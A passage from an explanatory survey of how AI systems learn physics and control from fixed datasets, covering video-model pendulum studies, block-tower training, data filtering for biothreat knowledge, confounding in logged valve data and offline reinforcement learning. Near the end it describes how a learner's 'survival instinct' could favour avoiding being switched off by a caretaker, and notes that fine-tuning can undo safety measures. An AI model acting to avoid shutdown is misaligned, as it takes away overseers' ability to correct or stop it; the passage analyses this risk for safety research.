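3. Wide swings should take longer than narrow ones. Five models reproduced this after seeing two seconds of earlier motion.

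For a pendulum released at angle *θ*₀ (in radians), the time for one full swing is approximately

*T* ≈ *T*ₙ(1 + *θ*₀²/16),

where *T*ₙ is the time for a very small swing. Between 10 and 60 degrees it grows by only about 7%. In the training videos the effect was smaller still, because most swings were narrow: it accounted for 0.74% of the lamp's squared displacement. The models learned it anyway.

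The models were less reliable when they had to infer the starting conditions. Given only a still picture of the lamp at 60 degrees, one model left it hanging in mid-air. Given two seconds of true motion, the same model made it swing correctly. Only one of the six models reproduced the third property from a single frame, and it did so in three of four runs. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong video does not necessarily mean the model has not learned the law, since it may have misjudged the state the law applies to. The models had more difficulty with sudden events. In an extension to a block that rocks and strikes the floor, the block's loss of speed at impact was only 31% of the correct value.

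The researchers also tested changes that the training videos never showed, by halving, replacing or stopping the shaking halfway through some videos. The best model followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases. This is good evidence that a model can learn the effect of an intervention from stored data, but these data were unusually well suited to it. The simulated earthquake moved the ceiling regardless of what the lamp was doing, so each video was effectively a record of a clean experiment, whereas the caretaker chose the valve settings with the weather in mind.

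Earlier training on general video, a large stock of loosely relevant records, also seems to have helped the models apply a law in settings that the lamp videos did not cover. Two comparison models trained only on the lamp videos fitted them more closely than the best of the six pretrained models did, and also learned that wide swings take longer. But when a scene contained three hanging objects, these two models merged them into one, while all six pretrained models kept them apart.

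### Learning to build block towers

*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from records with learning by trial and error, which none of the studies above does. The researchers expected interaction to help. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input and answers in text.

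The images came from a simulator and showed towers of two to four coloured cubes. In one set, the top block was off-centre, and in the other, a loose block lay on the floor beside the tower. The model had four tasks: judge whether a tower was stable, move the top block sideways to the centre, move the loose block sideways to the centre, and move the loose block both sideways and up onto the tower. It answered the last three with one or two whole numbers.

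For each task, the researchers trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning and another on worked examples, for 10,000 steps each. The first copy gave 16 answers to every image, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. In the building tasks, an answer that left a stable tower scored 20*e*^(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance from the best position, so a perfect answer scored 20. Unstable results scored zero or less. The second copy saw the best answer for each image and learned to reproduce it without trying answers of its own.

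| Trained on | Tested on | Trial and error | Worked examples | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | Same task | 0.943 | 0.969 | 1 |
| Centring the top block | Same task | 19.999 | 20 | 20 |
| Centring the loose block | Same task | 19.998 | 20 | 20 |
| Lifting the loose block onto the tower | Same task | 17.313 | 19.86 | 20 |
| Judging stability | Centring the top block | 10.626 | 12.170 | 20 |
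| Centring the top block | Centring the loose block | −0.152 | −0.256 | 20 |
| Lifting the loose block onto the tower | Centring the loose block | 5.396 | 19.316 | 20 |

Both methods worked on the task used for training, but neither generalised reliably. In the clearest failure, the copy that learned to centre the top block scored about zero on the loose block, although that task differs only in its larger distances. The difference in the last row is partly due to format, because the trial-and-error copy kept giving two numbers where the task required one. Counting only valid answers raises its average to 12.772.

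Some learning carried over between centring the top block and judging stability, both of which depend on how far off-centre the block is. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper gives two different stability scores, 0.788 and 0.624, for the trial-and-error copy after it had learned to centre blocks. On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, the copies trained to judge stability scored 0.60 after trial and error and 0.59 after worked examples. Guessing would score about 0.5, and people did better than both copies.

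Before any of this training, probes could already decode both the stability of a tower and the position of its top block from the model's activations, and neither method changed that much. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues point out that a few pixels near the middle of the image are enough to determine the answer, so the probes' success may not reflect much understanding. However, a copy of an older model that had learned to centre blocks needed fewer examples to learn to judge stability than an untrained copy did, so some of what it had learned was transferable, even though the first test had not shown this.

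Training the older model for up to 48,000 steps made it specialise further. A 32-billion-parameter model did not generalise meaningfully after reinforcement learning, and generalised a little after training on worked examples. Interaction may have one advantage. When the older model learned two tasks in succession, the copy trained by trial and error retained the first, while the copy trained on worked examples quickly got worse at it. Mixing the two tasks largely solved that problem.

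These results are evidence against the view that any trial and error will give a model a general grasp of physics. They are much weaker evidence about experimentation, because the interaction was so limited. The model saw one picture, gave one answer and received one number. It never saw a tower fall. The reward also indicated the same best position that the worked examples stated, so the two copies learned from nearly the same information. In one variation the model saw the results of two earlier moves before making its own, but it had not chosen those moves, and what it learned did not transfer to the single-picture version.

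A closer test would use Held and Hein's design, in which one model would choose where to push the blocks and watch what happened, and a second would train on the same footage. The copy trained on worked examples is also a poor stand-in for a passive observer, because someone who already knew the right answers prepared its data.

### Choosing what the dataset leaves out

A fixed dataset as large as K2-Horizon's stored text can contain physics textbooks, repair manuals and the results of experiments that other people ran. Fixing the dataset doesn't remove any of this material, so developers who want a model to lack certain knowledge have to take it out.

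Developers already remove material on dangerous subjects from training data. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as promising, and apparently better at preventing complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than simple ones, such as producing offensive text. The report adds that developers struggle to find every harmful document in a very large dataset, and that removing an ability can also remove legitimate uses.

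In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from the data of some of them. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training could withstand. By comparison, Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples can undo methods that try to make a finished model forget. The filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it in the input.

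A model can piece together a fact that was filtered out of its training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned language models on statements of the distance between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. No statement named the city, but afterwards a model could name it as Paris and answer questions about it. In another test, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated facts. The Paris example also depended on what the model already knew about Paris, so it shows that a model can connect scattered hints to existing knowledge, which is easier than reconstructing a whole missing subject.

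Everyday physics would be much harder to filter out of training data than biological threats. Text about dangerous pathogens is a small and fairly distinct part of the internet, while evidence about heat, weight and friction appears in cookery books, weather reports and almost any video of a moving object. The lamp experiment also suggests that making evidence scarce may not prevent learning, since five models learned an effect that accounted for less than 1% of the motion in their training data. A filter thorough enough to hide how rooms warm up would probably leave a model of little use for heating a building or for most other tasks.

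Local details are easier to withhold. Few documents record which switch isolates a particular boiler or what code the caretaker uses to override the controller, and Llama-2's weak New York results suggest that models learn obscure places poorly even when nobody filters them out of the training data. Controlling a particular building depends heavily on such details, but a deployed controller might get many of them from its input, such as sensor readings or an attached manual.

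## What records leave open about the effects of actions

A building's logs contain local details that general text lacks, such as how quickly each room warms up. A system trained on them can still misjudge what the heating valves do, because the caretaker had reasons for choosing each setting and never tried some settings.

### The valve and the weather

Suppose the logs cover 2,000 days, half cold and half mild. Each morning the caretaker opens or closes a single valve, opening it on 90% of cold days and 10% of mild days.

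| Weather | Valve | Days | Days with a warm room | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Closed | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Cold | Open | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Mild | Closed | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| Mild | Open | 100 | 95 | 95% |

Opening the valve makes the room more likely to be warm in both kinds of weather. But when all the days are counted together, the room was warm on 545 of the 1,000 days with the valve open (54.5%) and on 730 of the 1,000 days with it closed (73%). The rate was lower with the valve open because 900 of those 1,000 days were cold. A learner that saw only the valve and the room would conclude that opening the valve cools the room. The weather is a confounder, a common cause of an action and an outcome that makes their association in records misleading about the action's effect.

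Now suppose the owner wires the valve open every day, whatever the weather. Half of those days will be cold and half mild, so

*P*(warm | do(open)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725.

Wiring the valve shut gives a 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45 chance of a warm room. Opening the valve by intervention therefore raises that chance from 45% to 72.5%. But in the logs without the weather, the room is warm 73% of the time when the valve is shut and 54.5% of the time when it is open, so opening it appears to lower the chance.

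The 54.5% is still correct as a forecast. An open valve is a sign of cold weather, so a visitor who knows only that the valve is open should expect a warm room with that probability. A predictor trained only on the valve and the room would learn this number and reach a low loss. The number is misleading only when a controller uses it to choose a valve setting.

If the logger recorded the weather, the logs are enough. The learner finds the share of warm days for each kind of weather *w* separately, then averages according to how common each kind is:

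*P*(warm | do(open)) = Σ *P*(*w*) *P*(warm | open, *w*), summed over *w*.

Every term on the right comes from the table, and the answer is 72.5%. This works only if the logs include every common cause of the valve setting and the room's warmth, and if the caretaker sometimes made the unusual choice in each kind of weather.

If the logs omit the weather, no analysis of them can recover the effect of opening the valve. Suppose the caretaker of a second building decides by tossing a coin, and the valve there is connected wrongly, so that opening it really does lower the chance of a warm room from 73% to 54.5%. Records of the valve and the room would show exactly the same proportions in both buildings. A learner with two million days of these records could not tell which building they came from, so it could not tell whether opening the valve makes a warm room more likely, as it does in the first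 building, or less likely.

The logs do set some limits on the effect of opening the valve. Nobody knows what opening it would have done on the days when it was closed. With the valve always open, the chance of a warm room would be between 27.25%, if opening it would have left the room cold on all of those days, and 77.25%, if opening it would have warmed the room on all of them. By the same reasoning, the chance with the valve always closed is between 36.5% and 86.5%. Compared with keeping the valve closed, keeping it open could therefore lower the chance of a warm room by as much as 59.25 percentage points or raise it by as much as 40.75.

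A different problem arises if the caretaker always responds to the weather in the same way, and recording the weather does not solve it. If the caretaker opened the valve on every cold day and closed it on every mild day, the logs would show warm rooms on 50% of cold days and 80% of mild ones. They would contain no cold days with the valve closed, so the learner could not compare the 50% with how often rooms are warm on such days.

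A controller that learns online avoids confounding because it sets the valve itself. Even if it could not see the weather, it would learn that opening the valve helps by trying both settings. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning generally assumes there is no confounding, because it is designed for a learner that can intervene. That assumption can fail when someone else chose the actions.

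### Three levels of causal knowledge

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he links to seeing, doing and imagining. An example of an associational question is how likely a room is to be warm, given that the valve is open. The matching interventional question is how likely the room is to be warm if someone opens the valve. A counterfactual question is whether, on a particular day when the valve was closed and the room was cold, opening the valve would have made a difference.

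*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that knowledge at one level is almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level. The paper describes the world with a structural causal model, which has four parts: the observed variables, the unobserved background variables, a function that sets each observed variable from some of the others, and a probability distribution over the background variables. An intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant. In the building, this means replacing the caretaker's rule for setting the valve with the value "open".

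The causal hierarchy theorem concerns whether levels can collapse. A collapse means that every model that agrees with the true one at a lower level also agrees with it at a higher level. If the true model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse is zero. The result is stronger for the step from seeing to doing, where a collapse never happens. Some other model always produces the same observations as the true one but different effects of actions. When the observed variables depend on one another, the proof constructs a model in which a single hidden variable sets all of them and none affects any other. For the building, such a model would produce identical logs even though the valve had no effect.

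Bareinboim and colleagues also give a medical example of the opposite error. Survival was 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a certain drug than among those who did not, because doctors had picked out the patients whom the drug would help. About 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken it. A policy that learned from the raw association and treated everyone would lead to 25% survival, compared with 40% if nobody were treated, even though the records came from doctors who were choosing well.

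Skilled decisions can thus make records more misleading, because a skilled person responds to more of the situation than the logger captures. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) makes a related point about robot control. Without hidden common causes, data from a competent policy that tried a good range of actions yields a near-optimal controller, but adding such data does not help standard methods when the learner cannot observe key factors.

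### What closes the gap

The hierarchy theorem limits what a learner can infer from observations alone, but a fixed dataset can also contain records of interventions. For example, a model can learn from a report of a trial in which engineers opened valves on randomly chosen days, without having run the trial. Most people likewise know that the Moon causes tides because they learned it from others. Large text datasets include many reports of interventions, which may even teach a model how to run its own experiments after deployment. The theorem means that causal inference needs some assumption or information beyond the observations, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general proof that such inference is impossible.

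General knowledge improves what a learner can conclude from local records only if the learner applies it to them. A language model may state correctly that radiators warm rooms, while a controller fitted to the valve and room columns still learns that the room is warm on 54.5% of days with the valve open and 73% with it closed. Suppose the learner knows from a heating manual that opening a valve never turns a warm room into a cold one. The chance of a warm room with the valve always open must then be at least 63.75%, the share of warm days in the logs, and the chance with it always closed can be no higher than that. This narrows the possible effect of opening the valve to an increase of between 0 and 40.75 percentage points. The learner can now rule out the wrongly connected valve, but it still can't tell whether opening this valve helps much.

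Random variation is even more informative. If the caretaker set the valve by tossing a coin on 100 days, it would be open on about 50 of them, and the expected difference in warmth would be the true 27.5 points, with a standard error of about 9.5. So 100 randomised days would usually reveal the direction of an effect that appears reversed in 2,000 ordinary days. Tossing a coin makes the valve setting independent of the weather, even if nobody records the weather. A fixed dataset can include such days, because it does not matter who tosses the coin. The simulated earthquakes from which video models learned how a lamp swings were variation of this kind.

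*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible. Developers may have to use a proxy, such as the temperature in a stairwell. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, found that a policy using a slightly noisy proxy for the hidden factor kept earning high rewards under strong confounding, while a standard policy got worse. Noisier proxies may be less reliable. In the building example, suppose the stairwell reading correctly identifies 90% of cold days and 90% of mild days. Averaging over the reading instead of the weather gives 61.5% for an open valve and 62.1% for a closed one. This removes most of the false harm from opening the valve but shows none of the benefit. Developers who knew how often the reading was wrong could correct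 for it.

Another approach is to accept the uncertainty and measure it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a sensitivity analysis in which the analyst sets a limit on how strongly a hidden factor could influence the link between action and outcome, then calculates the range of values a policy might have. If the range is wide, the analyst should not trust the evaluation without more data. The analyst has to choose the limit by judgement because the logs cannot be used to determine it.

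### Why learners overrate untried actions

Even when the logs record every common cause, they say nothing direct about actions that nobody took. Reinforcement learning handles this badly by default, because of the way it estimates values. Many algorithms learn a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected total of future rewards after taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting well from then on. A standard update after a recorded step is

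*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over all actions *a*′ available there, and *γ* is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The update uses the learner's own estimate for *s*′ as part of the target, which researchers call bootstrapping. On a fixed dataset it can go wrong as follows:

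1. The network gives an estimate for every valve setting in situation *s*′, including settings that the caretaker never used there. Those estimates are extrapolations, some too high and some too low.
2. The maximum picks out whichever estimate is highest, which tends to be one that is too high.
3. The update copies this excess into the value of the earlier situation *s*, and later updates carry it further back.
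4. After training, the controller chooses the overrated setting.

Suppose ten untried settings are each worth 10, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 11.5 on average. An online learner would try that setting, get a lower result than estimated and reduce the estimate, but an offline learner can't make this correction because it can't try the setting.

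The errors can build up over long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested offline methods on tasks that require long sequences of decisions, using datasets of up to a billion recorded steps. Many standard methods stopped improving as the data grew, which the paper attributes to errors in the estimates accumulating over the length of the task. Its own method improves results by shortening the chain of estimates. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) takes this further with an algorithm that outperformed four alternatives, especially on the longest tasks. Better algorithms produced better results from the same kind of records, so part of the difficulty lies in the learning method and not in missing information.

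### How much more data offline learning can need

Researchers measure coverage by comparing how often a new policy would meet each combination of situation and action with how often the dataset contains it. Apart from a correction for the length of the task, the definition that Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) use in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* is

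*C* = max *d*(*s*, *a*) / *μ*(*s*, *a*),

where *d* is the frequency under the new policy, *μ* is the frequency in the data, and the maximum is over all combinations. A controller that always opened the valve would have it open in mild weather on 50% of days, against 5% in the caretaker's logs, so *C* is 10. If the caretaker had never opened it in mild weather, *C* would be infinite.

Good data do not always make offline learning feasible. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an offline learner could achieve with the best dataset that anyone could specify in advance ("batch" is another word for offline). The proof makes three assumptions in the learner's favour:

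- The value of each action under the best policy is a weighted sum of *d* + 1 known features, so the learner only has to find the weights.
- For each action in the dataset, the learner sees the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what follows, as though it had infinitely many records of that action.
- A helper who knows the whole class of problems, but not which one the learner faces, chooses what to record.

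Some problems still require a dataset whose size grows exponentially with *d*, roughly as (1/(1 − *γ*))^*d*. An online learner can solve the same problems with *d* + 1 trials. The exact bound is smaller than this rough expression, but for *d* = 21 and *γ* = 0.99 it is still more than 200 billion recorded actions, compared with 22 online trials.

In these problems, the learner can take a guaranteed reward of one half or choose a point in a *d*-dimensional ball. In one version, no point in the ball gives a reward. In the other, points in a tiny region do, and aiming at its centre is worth twice the guaranteed reward. The region could be in so many places that no dataset of reasonable size covers them all, and outside it the two versions produce identical records. But what happens after each choice depends on how closely the chosen point lines up with the region, so an online learner can locate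 the region in *d* trials and use one more to check whether it gives a reward.

The online learner's advantage comes from choosing its last trial after seeing the results of the others. Developers could make that choice for a system trained on a fixed dataset by collecting *d* records, studying them, collecting one more and then training the system on all of them. The theorem therefore applies only to fixed datasets whose contents someone specified before seeing any results.

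Lower bounds of this type also describe worst cases. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, explains that with too little data, some example is unsolvable whichever algorithm one uses. Zanette adds that under the same assumptions, the difficulty disappears if the task has a fixed number of steps. Nothing suggests that heating a building resembles the worst case here, a search for a tiny region in a 21-dimensional ball.

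Liu and colleagues found that an offline learner can be unable to tell which of two opening moves is better, even when the data cover the best policy well. In their example, *C* is no higher than 2, and the learner has only four candidate value functions, one of which is correct. The number of records it needs grows with the square root of the number of situations or with 1/Δ², whichever is smaller, where Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the next best. They explain that online learning differs because only an online learner can act on a hypothesis and collect data that bear on it. They also identify several conditions under which offline learning succeeds with a moderate amount of data, such as when the best action is clearly better than the rest.

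### Two learners, one stream of data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a machine-learning counterpart to Held and Hein's kitten carousel experiment. They trained pairs of agents on Atari video games. The active agent played, and both agents learned from its experience, using the same algorithm, network design and batches of data in the same order. The passive agent played only when the researchers tested it.

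Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been sufficient for their active partners. The two agents in each pair gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, their preferred actions differed in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overrated some actions, and increasingly so as training continued.

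Bootstrapping contributed less to the problem than earlier work had suggested. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets, it stopped overrating actions relative to the active agent, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. They concluded that the passive agent fails mainly because a flexible network extrapolates wrongly to actions that are rare in the data.

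Another version of the experiment supports this. The researchers trained one agent to play well and then made an exact copy. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued to train on the original's games. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though it was learning from games played just as it would have played them at the start. Its performance also collapsed when the researchers replaced bootstrapping with ordinary prediction of the total rewards that followed each recorded action. The copy predicted those totals well but misjudged unusual actions, and a few such mistakes were enough to lead it into situations where it played badly.

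When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent did better relative to it. Replacing 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data with records of its own play substantially reduced the gap between the two, and an even mixture closed it. Additional training on the same data made the passive agent perform worse. These results fit the account in which an online learner exposes its own errors by acting on them.

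The experiments are a poor guide to what the best offline methods can do, because the passive agents had no protection against overrating unfamiliar actions. Ostrovski and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier work that got strong offline results from 200 million recorded steps, whereas their own agents drew on only the latest one million. They conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed data, but they limit that claim to training without strong constraints. The difficulty also concerns learning to act, as the copy whose play collapsed still predicted the games in its dataset well.

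### Pessimism

The usual protection is pessimism, which means valuing poorly recorded actions low so that the learned policy avoids them. When there are few enough situations to count, the learner can subtract a penalty that depends on the number of records:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* E[*V*(*s*′)] − *c*/√*n*(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the average recorded reward, E[*V*(*s*′)] is the estimated value of the situation that follows, *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the action appears in the data, and *c* sets the strength of the pessimism.

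Suppose a warm day in the building earns a reward of 1, *c* is 1 and later days are ignored. In mild weather, the open valve scores 0.95 − 1/√100 = 0.85 and the closed valve scores 0.80 − 1/√900 ≈ 0.77, so the controller opens the valve. If the logs held only 16 mild days with the valve open, the open valve would score 0.95 − 1/√16 = 0.70, and the controller would leave it closed. The building would then be warm on 80% of mild days instead of 95%, because the controller had too little evidence for the better setting.

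In return, pessimism greatly reduces how much the data must cover. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, the guarantees for methods without pessimism require data that cover every policy under consideration, while a pessimistic learner can do about as well as any single policy that the data cover well. The survey contrasts this with online learning, where researchers often build in optimism about unfamiliar actions so that the learner explores them.

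Large networks rarely encounter the same situation twice, so instead of using the count, some practical methods penalise the policy for departing from recorded behaviour, and others restrict the maximum in the update to recorded actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that many of these methods amount to planning for the worst environment within a range of possibilities.

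Stronger pessimism does not always make generalisation worse. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) studies problems with symmetries and proves that a learner can generalise optimally however strong its pessimism is, as long as the pessimism respects the symmetry. Mild pessimism that breaks the symmetry can do arbitrarily worse. Suppose a building has two mirror-image wings, and the caretaker experimented only in the east one. A penalty based on how often each setting was tried in each wing would discourage a setting in the west wing that works well in the east. Developers could fix this by adding mirrored copies of the east wing's records to the dataset.

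Pessimism does not protect against confounding. Its penalty is large only where records are scarce, and many records show the misleading association between the valve and the room. Without the weather column, the open valve scores 0.545 − 1/√1000 ≈ 0.51 and the closed valve about 0.70, so a pessimistic controller wrongly prefers the closed valve, as a controller without the penalty would.

### Sensible behaviour under wrong rewards

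Pessimism can also make a policy behave well for reasons unrelated to its reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward quickly without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often hopped better than the policy that had produced the data, and in some cases better than policies trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, even though none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

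The explanation lies in both the algorithm and the data. A pessimistic learner assigns a low value to anything that leads outside the recorded situations, so it selects courses of action that stay inside them for a long time. Li, Misra and colleagues call this a survival instinct. In the hopping data, recording stopped whenever the robot fell, so the long recordings are those in which it stayed up, and the policy has to keep hopping to remain within the data. Simple imitation doesn't take later consequences into account, so it can copy a recorded action that leads to a fall a few steps later.

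They express the instinct as a constrained problem in which the learner maximises whatever reward the data contain, but never leaves the recorded combinations of situation and action. If every policy that meets this constraint is nearly optimal for the true task, the reward hardly matters. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will then do well at the true task when trained with any of the wrong rewards considered. It also follows that if the dataset covers only safe situations, and some safe policy can stay within it, the learned policy will, with high probability, visit only safe situations.

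Results were much weaker when the data lacked this helpful bias. In one task, where every recording of a simulated two-legged runner lasts 1,000 steps, training with the wrong rewards mostly produced policies no better than the recorded behaviour. When the recordings came from many different policies, agents could stay within the data in many ways and generally needed the true reward to choose a good one. Results also depended on the algorithm. The two algorithms proven to be pessimistic were the most robust to wrong rewards, while Conservative Q-Learning, a popular method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions, failed almost completely on one of the walking tasks.

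### Whether staying close to the records is safe

The corollary suggests a simple safety method, which is to delete the dangerous parts of the records and train a pessimistic learner on the rest. Li, Misra and colleagues tried this on a benchmark in which simulated robots must avoid hazards. After they removed every step recorded as a safety violation, ordinary offline algorithms performed about as well as the best specialised safe methods, and violations were generally few except in tasks that involved moving in a circle. They describe these results as preliminary.

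Staying close to recorded behaviour can also limit the damage from confounding. Suppose neither the logs nor the new controller includes the weather. A controller that acts on the raw association keeps the valve closed, and the room is warm on 45% of days. A controller that opens the valve as often as the caretaker did, without knowing on which days, raises this to 58.75%. That is still below the caretaker's 63.75% and the 72.5% that would result from leaving the valve open all the time.

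This protection depends on what the records contain. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that the bias in a dataset may conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward would not produce the right behaviour. If the caretaker routinely overheated the top floor, a controller that stays close to the logs will do the same. Deleting hazardous records also does not protect against harms that the logger never measured. The protection also weakens when the building changes. After a window breaks, every available setting may lead to temperatures that the logs do not contain, so a rule against leaving the data does not help the controller choose a setting.

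Keeping a policy close to its training data constrains it less when the data are broad. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which agents collected the data by exploring widely without any reward. Ordinary algorithms trained on these data outperformed specialised offline ones, presumably because few actions remained unfamiliar enough for the algorithms to overrate them. But when a dataset covers nearly everything, staying within it rules out almost nothing, and the policy's behaviour then depends on its reward. Developers who widen coverage to improve performance therefore give up some of the safety that narrow coverage provided. For example, a dataset as broad as the internet describes people seizing control as well as giving it up, so a system could do either and still stay within the data.

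The survival instinct may also be undesirable in itself. A learner that places a low value on whatever follows the end of a recording has an incentive to keep its run going. For a hopping robot, this means not falling over. If the recordings in a heating dataset ended whenever the caretaker switched the system off, the same incentive could favour settings that make the caretaker less likely to switch it off. The policy would be limited to actions that appear in the logs, which would rule out new ones such as locking the caretaker out. Developers would need to include ordinary shutdowns, and what follows them, in the data to keep pessimism about unfamiliar situations from conflicting with willingness to be switched off.

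## How the accuracy of a world model limits control

Gaps in a system's world model reduce its control more in some tasks than in others. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees by turning the boiler on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, without predicting anything. But a controller that must choose a week's settings in advance needs to know how the building will respond. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour could come from sensing and reacting, as the thermostat does.

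### The good regulator theorem

The opposite view, that good control requires a world model, is older. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published an influential theorem as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which seems to settle the question in favour of world models.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that Conant and Ashby proved much less than this. Their result is that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment (its unpredictability) must have a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same action in the same situation. Conant and Ashby then treat the policy itself as the model, because it assigns an action to every state. By that definition, even a policy that assigns the same action to every state can be a model. For example, if half open were the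 best setting for a valve in all weathers, a valve stuck half open would count as a model of the building.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger connection by requiring more of the agent, which must be able to achieve many different goals in the same environment. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. *P* is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. In the building, *P* could be the chance that a cold room is warm an hour after the controller opens the valve. A world model is a set of estimates, written *P̂*, of all these probabilities.

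A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state in the next step or at any later time. The depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate *δ* limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the highest chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy would succeed half the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must succeed at least 45% of the time.

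If an agent meets this standard for some *n* greater than 1, its choices alone determine estimates that satisfy

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at *n* = 11 and 0.07 at *n* = 101. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore encode more accurate models. A high failure rate weakens this requirement but doesn't remove it. With *δ* = 0.9, an agent needs only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it achieves that for goals up to depth 901, its choices still reveal *P* to within 0.07.

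The requirement is weaker for rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the bound at *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1 is about 0.015. This is larger than *P*, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to know that a one-in-a-hundred fault can happen.

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, that its policy is deterministic, that the probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes irreversible events, such as the building burning down.

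### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof uses goals that turn the agent's first action into a bet. Suppose the heating controller can press a green or a red button, neither of which affects the heating. It then goes through *N* trials. In each one it waits until the room is cold, opens the valve and finds out whether the room becomes warm. An experimenter gives it this goal: press green and get a warm room at most *k* times, or press red and get a warm room more than *k* times. The experimenter then works out *P* as follows:

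1. Set the goal with *k* = 0 and note which button the controller presses.
2. Repeat with *k* = 1, 2 and so on up to *N*, looking only at the first action each time.
3. Find the value *k*\* at which the controller switches from red to green. For low values of *k*, more than *k* warm rooms is the better bet, and for high values, at most *k* is better. The best point to switch is the median number of warm rooms in *N* trials.
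4. Divide *k*\* by *N* to get the estimate *P̂*.

Each trial uses two sub-goals: opening the valve in a cold room and getting the required result. The button adds one more sub-goal to the total, so a depth of 11 allows 5 trials and a depth of 101 allows 50.

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, a controller that meets the standard over 5 trials must switch at *k* = 2 or *k* = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.4 or 0.6. Over 50 trials it must switch at *k* = 25, which gives an estimate of 0.5, because one step earlier or later the worse bet has less than 90% of the better bet's chance of winning. The error is 0.1 over 5 trials and zero over 50, well below the theorem's limits of 0.24 and 0.07.

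This method needs only the controller's behaviour, whereas probing a language model requires access to its activations. It shows that the policy contains the information, but as Richens and colleagues point out, it does not show that the agent uses it to plan.

### Turning the theorem round

If accurate long-term control requires an accurate model, an agent with an inaccurate model cannot achieve it. For example, if *P* is 0.5, *δ* is 0.1, and the best estimate anyone could read from the agent's policy is off by 0.2, setting the left side of the inequality to 0.2 gives *n* − 1 ≤ 13.9. The agent can therefore meet the standard only up to a depth of 14, or six trials.

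That figure is an upper limit, so an agent may fail sooner. For example, a controller might plan perfectly but use a model in which opening the valve warms a cold room 70% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. If it must bet on whether the valve will warm the room at most twice in four trials or more than twice, it will choose more than twice, which has a 65% chance under its model. The true chance is 31%, against 69% for the other bet. This controller fails the standard at a depth of 9.

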